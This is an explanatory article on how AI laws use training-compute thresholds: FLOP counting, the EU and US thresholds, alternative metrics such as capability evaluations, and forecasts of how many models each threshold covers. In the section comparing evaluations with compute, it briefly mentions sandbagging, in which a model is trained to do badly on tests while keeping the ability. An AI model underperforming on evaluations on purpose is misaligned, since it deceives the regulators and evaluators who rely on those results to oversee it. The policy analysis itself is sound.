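# Turning AI policy goals into operational rules: training-compute thresholds and the exchange between experts and policymakers

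## Training compute and the laws that use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to identify the most capable AI models and give their developers extra safety duties. They usually set an amount, called a compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations, and attach a legal consequence to every model above it.

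A training-compute threshold is harder to apply than to write. Someone has to decide which operations count toward the total, how a company should calculate them, when it should report the result, and when the threshold itself should change. Legislators seldom know enough engineering to settle these questions, and engineers have no authority to settle them, so the two groups have to consult each other. They need to produce an operational rule, meaning one precise enough that two competent people who apply it to the same facts reach the same result.

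### How training uses up computation

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed plan for calculating with them. The parameters start out more or less random, so the output is gibberish until training adjusts them. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the computer uses the parameters to predict each next token in a stretch of text. In the backward pass, it calculates how far and in which direction to move each parameter to reduce the prediction errors. It then shifts all the parameters slightly and repeats the process with the next batch of text. A modern model trains on trillions of tokens.

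Doubling a model's parameters therefore roughly doubles the number of operations in the standard design, and doubling the training tokens doubles it again. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this is a practical advantage of training compute, since one number can stand in for separate limits on model size and data. One of the small models that the Commission used as a reference point has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

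Developers train models in stages. The first is pre-training, a large run on broad data, much of it from the internet, that gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then refines the model with methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Some of the data may be synthetic, meaning that an AI model produced it, and producing it also takes forward passes. The same model can therefore have more than one plausible compute total, depending on which of these steps a rule counts.

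Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measure the amount of work done, while chip makers advertise a chip's speed in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two because "FLOPs" can be short for either. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on how regulators should use these limits, illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. An A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The American laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations", which also includes arithmetic on whole numbers, though most AI training today uses floating-point operations.

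Ten A100s running at top speed for a year would perform about 10^23 FLOP, the lowest of the three numbers that matter in the law. Reaching the other two in a year would take a thousand A100s for 10^25 and ten thousand for 10^26. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the European Commission assumes in its worked examples that they reach half their top speed, so the realistic numbers of chips are about double. The H100, a later Nvidia chip, is roughly three times as fast as the A100. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. They considered the rental price they used rather optimistic, and their estimates leave out staff and everything except the final large run.

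Small differences in the exponent are easy to underestimate. A model trained with 10^26 operations took ten times the computation of one trained with 10^25, and a thousand times that of one trained with 10^23.

### Why more computation has tended to mean more capability

The case for regulating by compute rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models' loss, a measure of their prediction errors, falls fairly regularly as developers put more compute into training. Lower loss has usually accompanied better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands and tends to have more people relying on it. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these relationships is loose. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and on others an ability seemed to appear all at once. Scaling laws also only summarize past models,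 so the next training method may not follow them, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given level of ability requires. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk but still recommend it as a first filter, because a company can work out the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records on AI models, estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. Developers have been using faster chips (a factor of 1.4 a year), more of them (1.7) and longer training runs (1.5). At that pace, the training compute of leading models rises from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about nineteen months, less time than many legislatures need to pass a law.

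### The thresholds and where they stand

The 10^26 threshold first took legal effect in the United States through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required a company developing a model above that level to notify the federal government, report how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. No model on the market had crossed the threshold at the time, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of such legal definitions. The first to cross it was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order the month before, on his first day back in office, but state legislatures took up the threshold.

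The European Union had meanwhile chosen a threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, those that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. If the cumulative compute used to train such a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut this presumption. Unless it succeeds, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

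The second European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. It comes from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which explain how the Commission reads the Act. The threshold is only an indication. A model above it that generates language, or makes images or video from text, probably counts as general-purpose, but a system that can only transcribe speech does not, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP. Developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have lighter duties, mostly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The guidelines bind no one except, in practice, the Commission, which has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

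| Instrument | Threshold | What follows for a model above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Notice to the federal government; reports on security and red-teaming | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra safety duties | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
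| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10^23 FLOP, plus generation of language, or of images or video from text | Indication that the model is general-purpose | Published July 2025; not binding on developers |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties; the strictest only for developers with revenue above $500 million | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Much the same two tiers as California | Final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
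| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | The same two tiers, plus yearly independent audits for the upper one | Signed 6 July 2026; most of it takes effect 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | 10^26 operations | Federal duties for frontier developers; three-year block on state laws about model development | Discussion draft of 4 June 2026 |
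| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal) | 10^26 operations | Three tiers of duties, by revenue and AI spending; overrides the state laws on the same subject | Introduced 23 July 2026 and referred to committee; not law |

The three state laws are similar. California's came first, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it, mostly to match California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The first version defined large developers by their spending on compute and also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another, usually larger model. The amendments dropped both provisions and adopted California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. The final text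 also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law uses the same thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million. Illinois added the audit, which Wilson Sonsini lawyers call a first for a state AI law.

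In all three states, the compute threshold decides whether a model is a "frontier model", and the revenue test decides how much its developer has to do. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), every frontier developer has to publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Only those above the revenue threshold also have to write, publish and follow a full safety framework. Few companies are affected yet. Only a handful of models had passed 10^26 when Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* appeared in July 2026. According to the firm, though, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based.

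Congress may yet replace the state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares that draft with the state laws, notes that it added a revenue test even for the basic category of frontier developer. Seven weeks later the two representatives introduced the draft's frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold for models but classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For the top tier, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A young company that spends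 heavily and sells little would escape the strictest duties in California but could still face most of them under the federal bill. If it passed, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) page shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

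### Who takes part, and what each side supplies

Four groups turn these numbers into working rules. Legislators write the statute. Agency staff interpret and enforce it, in the EU at the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and in Illinois at the state's emergency management agency. Independent experts advise from universities, research institutes and public bodies such as the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Since June 2026 the AI Office has also had a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Developers train the models, keep the records and give advice. They usually know the most about how a training run really goes, but they also have the strongest interest in what the rule says, because they bear the burden if it is strict.

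Lawmakers set the goals and limits. They decide which harms to prevent, how much burden to put on small companies, and how soon the rule has to work. For example, the three state laws and the federal bill target incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, figures that no engineer can derive. Experts define terms, such as what an operation is and where training begins, and work out which models a given wording would cover. They also warn lawmakers about problems, such as how soon a number will go out of date or how a developer might avoid the rule by staying below it.

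Much of the exchange between experts and policymakers happens through drafts. Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft to collect comments from experts and the public, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Commission consulted the public on its guidelines for a month in spring 2025, took advice from a pool of experts that the Joint Research Centre had assembled, and adopted the text in July, two weeks before the duties began to apply.

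The AI Act does not fully specify which computation counts towards its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". Suppose an engineer has a model write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem, keeps the best 10 as training data and discards the other 90. The Act's preamble mentions synthetic data generation, so the computation for the 10 clearly counts, but the preamble does not address discarded outputs. If a developer spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP generating solutions and keeps one in ten, and the rest of the training takes 9 × 10^24, then counting only the kept solutions gives a total of 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Counting all of them gives 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission.

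An engineer can calculate the compute used to generate 100 solutions and explain why a developer would keep only 10, but can't say whether the legislature meant to count the discarded ones. The European Commission's reading, given in its guidelines, is that all 100 count. The question is still open in Illinois, because the engrossed text of SB 315 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" but doesn't mention synthetic data.

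## Turning a policy goal into something measurable

Experts can tell policymakers how well training compute, test scores or user numbers would serve a particular purpose, but policymakers have to define that purpose first. The same is true when choosing which operations to count. Policymakers need to name the harm and the models that could cause it, decide what legal effect the measure will have, and say whether it would be worse to catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

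### What policymakers have to decide first

Heim and Koessler break the work into five questions: which risks the rule should counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to some feature of those models, at what value of the metric the risk begins, and what developers of models above that value must do. The answers depend on one another. For example, a legislature that makes the duties stricter should, other things being equal, also raise the threshold so that the duties apply to fewer models.

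Naming the harm a policy targets can be enough to rule out a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend such thresholds only for large-scale harm from advanced general-purpose models. For unfair hiring software, they would regulate the use of AI in hiring, where training compute is usually not a useful measure of the risk. For copyright and privacy, they would place duties on every general-purpose model.

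Besides its general threshold, Executive Order 14110 set a lower one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a compute threshold made sense for specialised tools like AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. Researchers know little about how such tools improve with scale, and data quality matters much more for these tools. They also need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers.

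Policymakers must then decide how much legal weight to give the measure. It can be a first filter that selects models for a closer look, a presumption that the developer can rebut, or a final test. The EU uses 10^25 FLOP as a presumption. California, New York and Illinois include a threshold of 10^26 operations in their definitions of a frontier model, which comes close to a final test. A rough measure is safest as a filter, because a closer look can correct errors.

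Regulators outside AI already use numerical thresholds to decide which cases need closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and continues to a thorough assessment only when it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU's data protection law requires an impact assessment from anyone who processes sensitive data "on a large scale" but gives no number, so member states have chosen different thresholds.

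Any threshold that is easy to apply will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and moving it reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Catching a harmless model does little harm if its developer only has to send a notice. But if the developer has to run months of evaluations and the regulator has to check them, a few dozen harmless models could take up the staff who should be looking at the dangerous ones. Missing a dangerous model can lead to harm that the regulator can't undo by discovering the model later. The EU has made this trade-off less severe by letting the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, so a model that the threshold misses can still come under the rules later.

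Outside experts studied the 10^25 threshold for the Joint Research Centre. Their report, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), lists what still needed clarifying: which models the threshold should capture, when to update it, when developers should notify the authorities, how to verify what they report, and how to measure compute. The experts found these questions "difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective", because the answers also depend on the goals of the law and on practical limits. The report separates their suggestions from the open problems, several of which include questions for the regulator.

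One of those questions is whether the threshold should give early warning of what the largest new models can do, or capture every model that reaches a particular level of capability. For early warning, the regulator needs to see only the few largest models. To capture a fixed level of capability, it would have to lower the threshold as better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. No experiment can show which goal is right. Erben and colleagues also asked how many models the authorities could realistically evaluate, which depends on budgets and hiring. They suggested using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which makes sense only if the regulator can evaluate that many.

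The answers to technical questions don't depend on what anyone wants. Experts can find out how closely compute has tracked capability, how early a developer knows a training run's total compute, and how much rewording the prompt changes a test score. Once politicians have chosen which harm to prevent, experts have to forecast which models could cause it, often with little data.

### How compute compares with the alternatives

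Once it is clear what a measure must do, experts can compare candidates on the same criteria. Heim and Koessler did this for eleven metrics in 2024. The table shows their ratings for training compute and its four most discussed alternatives.

| Measure | Known before training? | Known before release? | Ease of measurement | Outsiders can check | Tracks risk | Tracks developer's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
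| Training compute | Yes | Yes | High | High | Medium | High |
| Number of parameters | Yes | Yes | High | High | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | No | Yes | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | No | Yes | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Number of users | No | Sometimes | High | Medium | High for some risks, low for others | Medium |

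These ratings are the two authors' judgements, which they call a first pass, and some look generous. For example, they rate capability evaluations "medium" for ease of measurement but describe them in the text as very challenging. Still, the pattern is plausible. The measures that track risk better than compute does are harder to determine or become available later.

Parameters are easy to count, but the count doesn't reflect how much data the model was trained on. Developers can also change the count without changing the model's capabilities much. In a "mixture of experts" design, each piece of text passes through only some of the parameters, so the total can be very large without making the model more capable. Pruning removes parameters from a finished model with little loss of capability.

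Capability evaluations are the most obvious alternative to compute thresholds, since they directly test abilities that compute only roughly indicates. But developers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so an evaluation can't trigger tighter security before training starts. Results vary with the wording of the prompt, and it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. Some developers may also want a low score, and could train a model to do badly on the tests while keeping the ability, which is known as sandbagging. Avoiding a compute threshold by training with less compute is less attractive, because it normally produces a worse model.

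A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* uses principal component analysis, a statistical method, to condense scores from a diverse set of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a simpler measure of capability. This reduces the influence of any one bad benchmark, but the developer still has to train the model before it can be tested.

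Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose a new training method needs only a third of the compute that an older one needed for the same performance. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the new method would then have an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The difficulty is defining "the same performance", which requires choosing a test and a model to compare against. If the test is prediction error, effective compute is little better than plain compute as an indicator of risk. If it is a benchmark, effective compute has all the problems of benchmarks. Heim and Koessler call the idea highly promising but advise regulators not to use it yet. They consider it more useful inside companies, which have the data to calculate it and can use it to decide when a model needs another round of safety tests.

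The number of users measures how many people a failure could affect. The AI Act lists it among the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-purpose AI model reach as criterion for systemic risk*, proposes a way to measure a model's reach for risks such as bias, which grow with use even if the model is far from the most advanced. A user count doesn't capture the risk from a model that criminals steal before its release, so it works better as a second way of finding risky models than as a replacement for compute.

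Heim and Koessler did not rate company revenue or research spending, which American legislators have used alongside compute. Revenue meets several of their criteria well, since a company knows last year's figure before it trains a model, auditors often check it, and it indicates who can afford to comply. But it describes the company rather than the model, and a rich company can release a harmless model while a start-up funded by investors can train a very capable one. The state laws therefore apply the revenue test only after compute has identified the model.

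Spending is closer to what lawmakers care about, but it is harder to define. Erben and colleagues considered a threshold based on training cost and found it feasible, but with "little upside" over compute. Each dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation as it did a year earlier, so the threshold would need regular adjustment to keep matching the same amount of computation. It is also unclear whether the total should include salaries and experiments. The same question has to be answered for a test of overall AI spending, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act.

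### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure, so they argue that it should trigger duties that are light and easy to reverse, while burdensome and lasting duties should depend on something more precise. A developer whose planned training run exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator, protect the model against theft and test it for dangerous abilities. The test results would then determine which safeguards the model needs, and the developer could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Models below the threshold would create no extra work for their developers or the regulator.

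They think the AI Act mostly fits this plan, since developers can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. But the duty to reduce risks seems to go further than a filter should. To fix this, they suggest matching the safeguards to the evaluation results in the code of practice, a detailed guide to complying with the Act.

Timing is still the strongest part of the argument. By Heim and Koessler's ratings, compute is the best of the few measures available before training starts. Erben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but Lennart Heim is an author of both studies, so this isn't independent support. The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their reasoning, but reply that regulators can set the threshold to capture a chosen number of top models. That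 makes the threshold easier to explain, but someone still has to choose how many models to capture, and that choice has no clear scientific justification either.

Another, more practical objection is that people tend to treat a filter as the test itself. A filter needs a second step, which is more expensive. Under the state laws, a model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The EU has a second step for models below its threshold, but the AI Office has to find them itself, since their developers have no duty to notify it. The qualities that make compute attractive to lawmakers also encourage this habit, because a company's lawyers can plan around a number much more easily than around a phrase like "high-impact capabilities".

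### From "significant generality" to 10^23 FLOP

The lower of the two European thresholds expresses a legal phrase as a number. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. The European Commission considered it unfeasible to list those tasks because the models have so many uses. It also wanted a simple test, since many developers, some of them small, would have to check whether the Act applied to them.

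The best clue was recital 98 in the Act's preamble. It treats a model as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on "a large amount of data" using self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data without human labels. The recital gives a number for the model's size but not for the amount of data. Since training compute reflects both, the AI Office could use a single compute figure instead. It asked how much compute developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters. Staff could then interpret the law by collecting examples of industry practice.

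The first proposed threshold, 10^22 FLOP, appeared in April 2025 in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, along with four unnamed reference models. Three were language models trained with about 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22 and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the fourth was an image generator trained with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest total was forty times the smallest, so "typically" covered a wide range of training compute.

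After the consultation, the Commission raised the threshold tenfold. It explained in a footnote that academic groups or research non-profits had trained several of the earlier examples only for research, and that such models didn't represent what the Act should cover. It dropped the two models with the smallest compute totals from the list, kept the other two and added six. Of these eight, one language model is below the new threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the image generator is almost exactly at it, and the other six are above. The law firm Freshfields pointed out in *EU AI Act unpacked 27* that fewer models would now be presumed to be general-purpose.

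Dropping the research models was partly a policy decision, although it looks like a correction to the data. It depended on whether the Act should cover models built by universities, which is a question about the Act's purpose, and the answer helped to move the threshold by a factor of ten.

The eight models are also weaker evidence than they seem. The smallest has 600 million parameters, too few to meet recital 98, yet it took more compute to train than the largest, which has 3.8 billion, because its developer used about eleven times as much data. More importantly, the Commission's annex gives compute figures for these models but no test results. It shows how much compute developers use to train small commercial models, but not that a model above 10^23 FLOP can do a wide range of tasks or that a model below it can't. The Commission relied on the recital for that claim.

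A compute threshold alone would also have covered large models that do only one thing, so both versions add a condition on what the model can generate.

| | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
| What the model can generate | Text, images or both | Language, as text or audio; images or video from text |
| Effect of meeting both conditions | Rebuttable presumption that the model is general-purpose | Indication that it is |
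| Reference models | Four, from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Eight, from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

The draft condition left out models that only produce speech, even if they were as capable as models that produce text, and the AI Office had to add an example to include them. The final version covers language, whether written or spoken. The Commission's reason is that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities.

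The legal effect also changed, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. Under the draft, a model above the threshold would have been general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary, and a model below it would have been presumed not to be. The final criterion is only indicative, and it has to be, because the Commission's counter-examples include narrow models that meet it. Most of the counter-examples use 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model that only plays chess or predicts the weather fails the condition on outputs, so the criterion correctly excludes it. But a speech transcriber meets both conditions, because a transcript is text, and is excluded only because it is so narrow. The same is true of a music generator that sings lyrics. Raising the threshold wouldn't fix this, since a narrow model can use as much compute as a broad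 one. Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

One of the Commission's counter-examples contains a mistake. A model that sharpens existing images doesn't generate them from text, so it should fail the condition on outputs. The Commission treats it as meeting the criterion and then excludes it for being narrow. That reasoning was correct under the draft, which counted any images, and the model is excluded either way. A model trained only on computer code is harder to classify. The AI Office used it in the draft as an example of a model that might be too narrow, but the final guidelines drop the example and say only that "text" includes code. Developers of such models therefore have to work out whether programming is one task or many.

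The Joint Research Centre's experts also designed a direct test of generality. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) chose four of 14 cognitive abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They recommend a set of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, labelled by a language model for how much of each ability they demand. A model's score for an ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time, and the average of its scores measures its generality.

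The results differ sharply from what the compute criterion implies. Llama-3.2-1B, a model of about the size that recital 98 mentions, averaged 1.61. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which once powered ChatGPT, averaged 2.30. GPT-4o averaged 3.90 and OpenAI's o1 averaged 5.33. Burden and colleagues tried cut-offs from about 3 to 4.5, and Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-3.5 Turbo would fall below all of them. They thought 4.0 matched what people intuitively consider general-purpose and gave GPT-4o as an example, although its average falls just short. They left the choice of cut-off to policymakers.

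The experts' test is closer to the wording of the definition, but it would be a poor first check for a small developer. The developer would need a finished model and a controlled set of tests, and the scale still needs calibrating against human performance. A naive check that only one person in 100,000 can answer a question would require testing about 100,000 people. The AI Office had already concluded in its draft that benchmarks were "too immature" to classify models reliably, though the Commission says it may take them into account in future.

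For now, the compute criterion is easy to apply, and people have already mistaken it for the definition. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said only that a model meeting both the compute and output conditions would be "indicatively considered" general-purpose. The same article cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models at that level of compute, and another 126 that might be. But EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reported that the guidelines "define" general-purpose models by compute and output. An EU announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* also treated the criteria as a definition, and left out images and video.

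Neither text shows that the AI Office applies the criterion this way. A company that relied on the announcement could still prepare documentation for a large transcription model that the Act doesn't cover, or wrongly conclude that its image generator was exempt.

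## Choosing the number

Choosing a compute threshold largely means counting models. Policymakers decide roughly how many models and developers the rule should cover, which depends on how many the regulator can examine properly. Experts then estimate how many models exceed each candidate threshold now and how many will in about three years. Before the threshold becomes law, both groups should look at the models just above and just below it, because the rule will treat them very differently.

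### How many models each number catches

When EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, few models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts four in Epoch AI's database of notable models up to the end of that year, and another 15 between 10^24 and 10^25. A threshold of 10^24 would therefore have caught almost five times as many. By April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26.

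Erben and colleagues, the outside experts who studied the threshold for the Joint Research Centre, recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26. They thought the lower threshold would cover too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk.

Estimates of training compute are too rough to justify a finely tuned threshold. Suppose a regulator chose 4 × 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at about 3.8 × 10^25, would fall just below it, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25, just above. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could fall on either side, because Erben and colleagues estimate its compute at 3.8 × 10^25 with a simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed one. Such a rule would sort these models partly by estimation error. It is better to set the threshold in a wide gap between models' compute estimates than in the middle of a cluster, even if the number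 is less round.

### Forecasting the count to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each power of ten of training compute by the end of each year to 2028. They began with the total compute available for all AI work, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. To get that figure, they averaged two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, giving the lower one three times as much weight, a choice they admit is subjective.

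They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models for users, to research experiments and to other work. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% of each year's training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, about 9% to models in the next tenfold band down, and so on.

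Finally, they filled each band with models of random size until its compute ran out. For example, a band with 3 × 10^27 FLOP would hold ten models averaging 3 × 10^26 FLOP each. The result depends heavily on the size of the largest run, which they allowed to range from 5% to 50% of the year's training compute. If the largest run takes a small share, there is room for many others of similar size. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, and the table gives the median result, with the range containing 90% of results in brackets.

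| Models trained with more than | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

By these medians, a threshold of 10^25 covers more than six times as many models as 10^26 at the end of 2025, but only about twice as many at the end of 2028. The choice between them matters most in the early years, because after that most new large models exceed both.

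Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is weaker evidence than a test on other years would be, because the trends came from those same years. The database includes only models that were expensive, widely used, highly cited or otherwise notable, so the true counts are probably higher, especially well below the frontier. However, it also includes some models that the European rules would not cover, such as those available only in China.

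Other forecasts exist, but they are not independent. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to forecast the number above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. They fitted two curves, and the uncertainty ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models. A regulator can't base hiring on a range that wide, but it can plan for the number to rise.

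The median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 may already be too high. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in July that only a handful had passed that level. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so nobody outside the companies can say how far off the forecast is.

### Fixed, relative and rank-based thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more new models each year because training runs keep growing. The difference between consecutive yearly medians in the table gives a rough count of these models. For 10^25, the count rises from about 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028, and for 10^26 from about 17 to 34. A regulator that could handle 10 to 20 new models a year could use 10^26 in 2026 but would need a threshold close to 10^27 by 2028.

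A relative threshold moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. It covered a median of 14 to 16 models in each year from 2025 to 2028. Narrowing the factor to about three lowered the median to 6 to 8, and widening it to about 30 raised it to 20 to 24.

These figures count only each year's new models, so the 2028 figure should be compared with the 48 new models above 10^25, not with the total of 165. The figures also look steady partly because they are medians. For the factor-of-ten rule in 2028, 90% of the simulations gave between 7 and 35 models. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so a regulator that had hired enough staff for 2020 would have had far too few in 2021.

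A rank-based threshold fixes the number of models covered, for example by covering the 15 models with the most training compute in a given year. Erben and colleagues suggested setting and updating an ordinary FLOP threshold with the aim of covering the top 10 to 20 models. They did not propose writing a rank into the law.

| | Fixed | Relative | Rank-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 10^26 FLOP | One-tenth of the largest known run | The year's 15 largest models |
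| New models caught, by the median forecast | About 17 in 2026, 34 in 2028 | About 15 in both years | 15 in both years |
| What the regulator must know | The compute of each model it regulates | The size of the largest run anywhere | The compute of every model that might make the list |
| What a developer knows when planning a run | The exact limit | The limit for the current period | Its own total, but not its rank |

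To apply a fixed threshold, the regulator only needs to compare each model's training compute with a published number. A relative threshold also requires data from every company that might have the largest model, including companies outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Suppose the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest known run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so models above 5 × 10^25 are covered. If another company has secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold should be four times higher, and the regulator is examining models that the rule was meant to leave out.

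Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers might also exploit such a rule by timing or choosing their disclosures to move the threshold. A company that announced a very large training run would raise the threshold for everyone, which might exempt its own smaller models from the rules. They suggest tying the threshold to the overall trend in frontier training compute, which would be harder for one company to shift.

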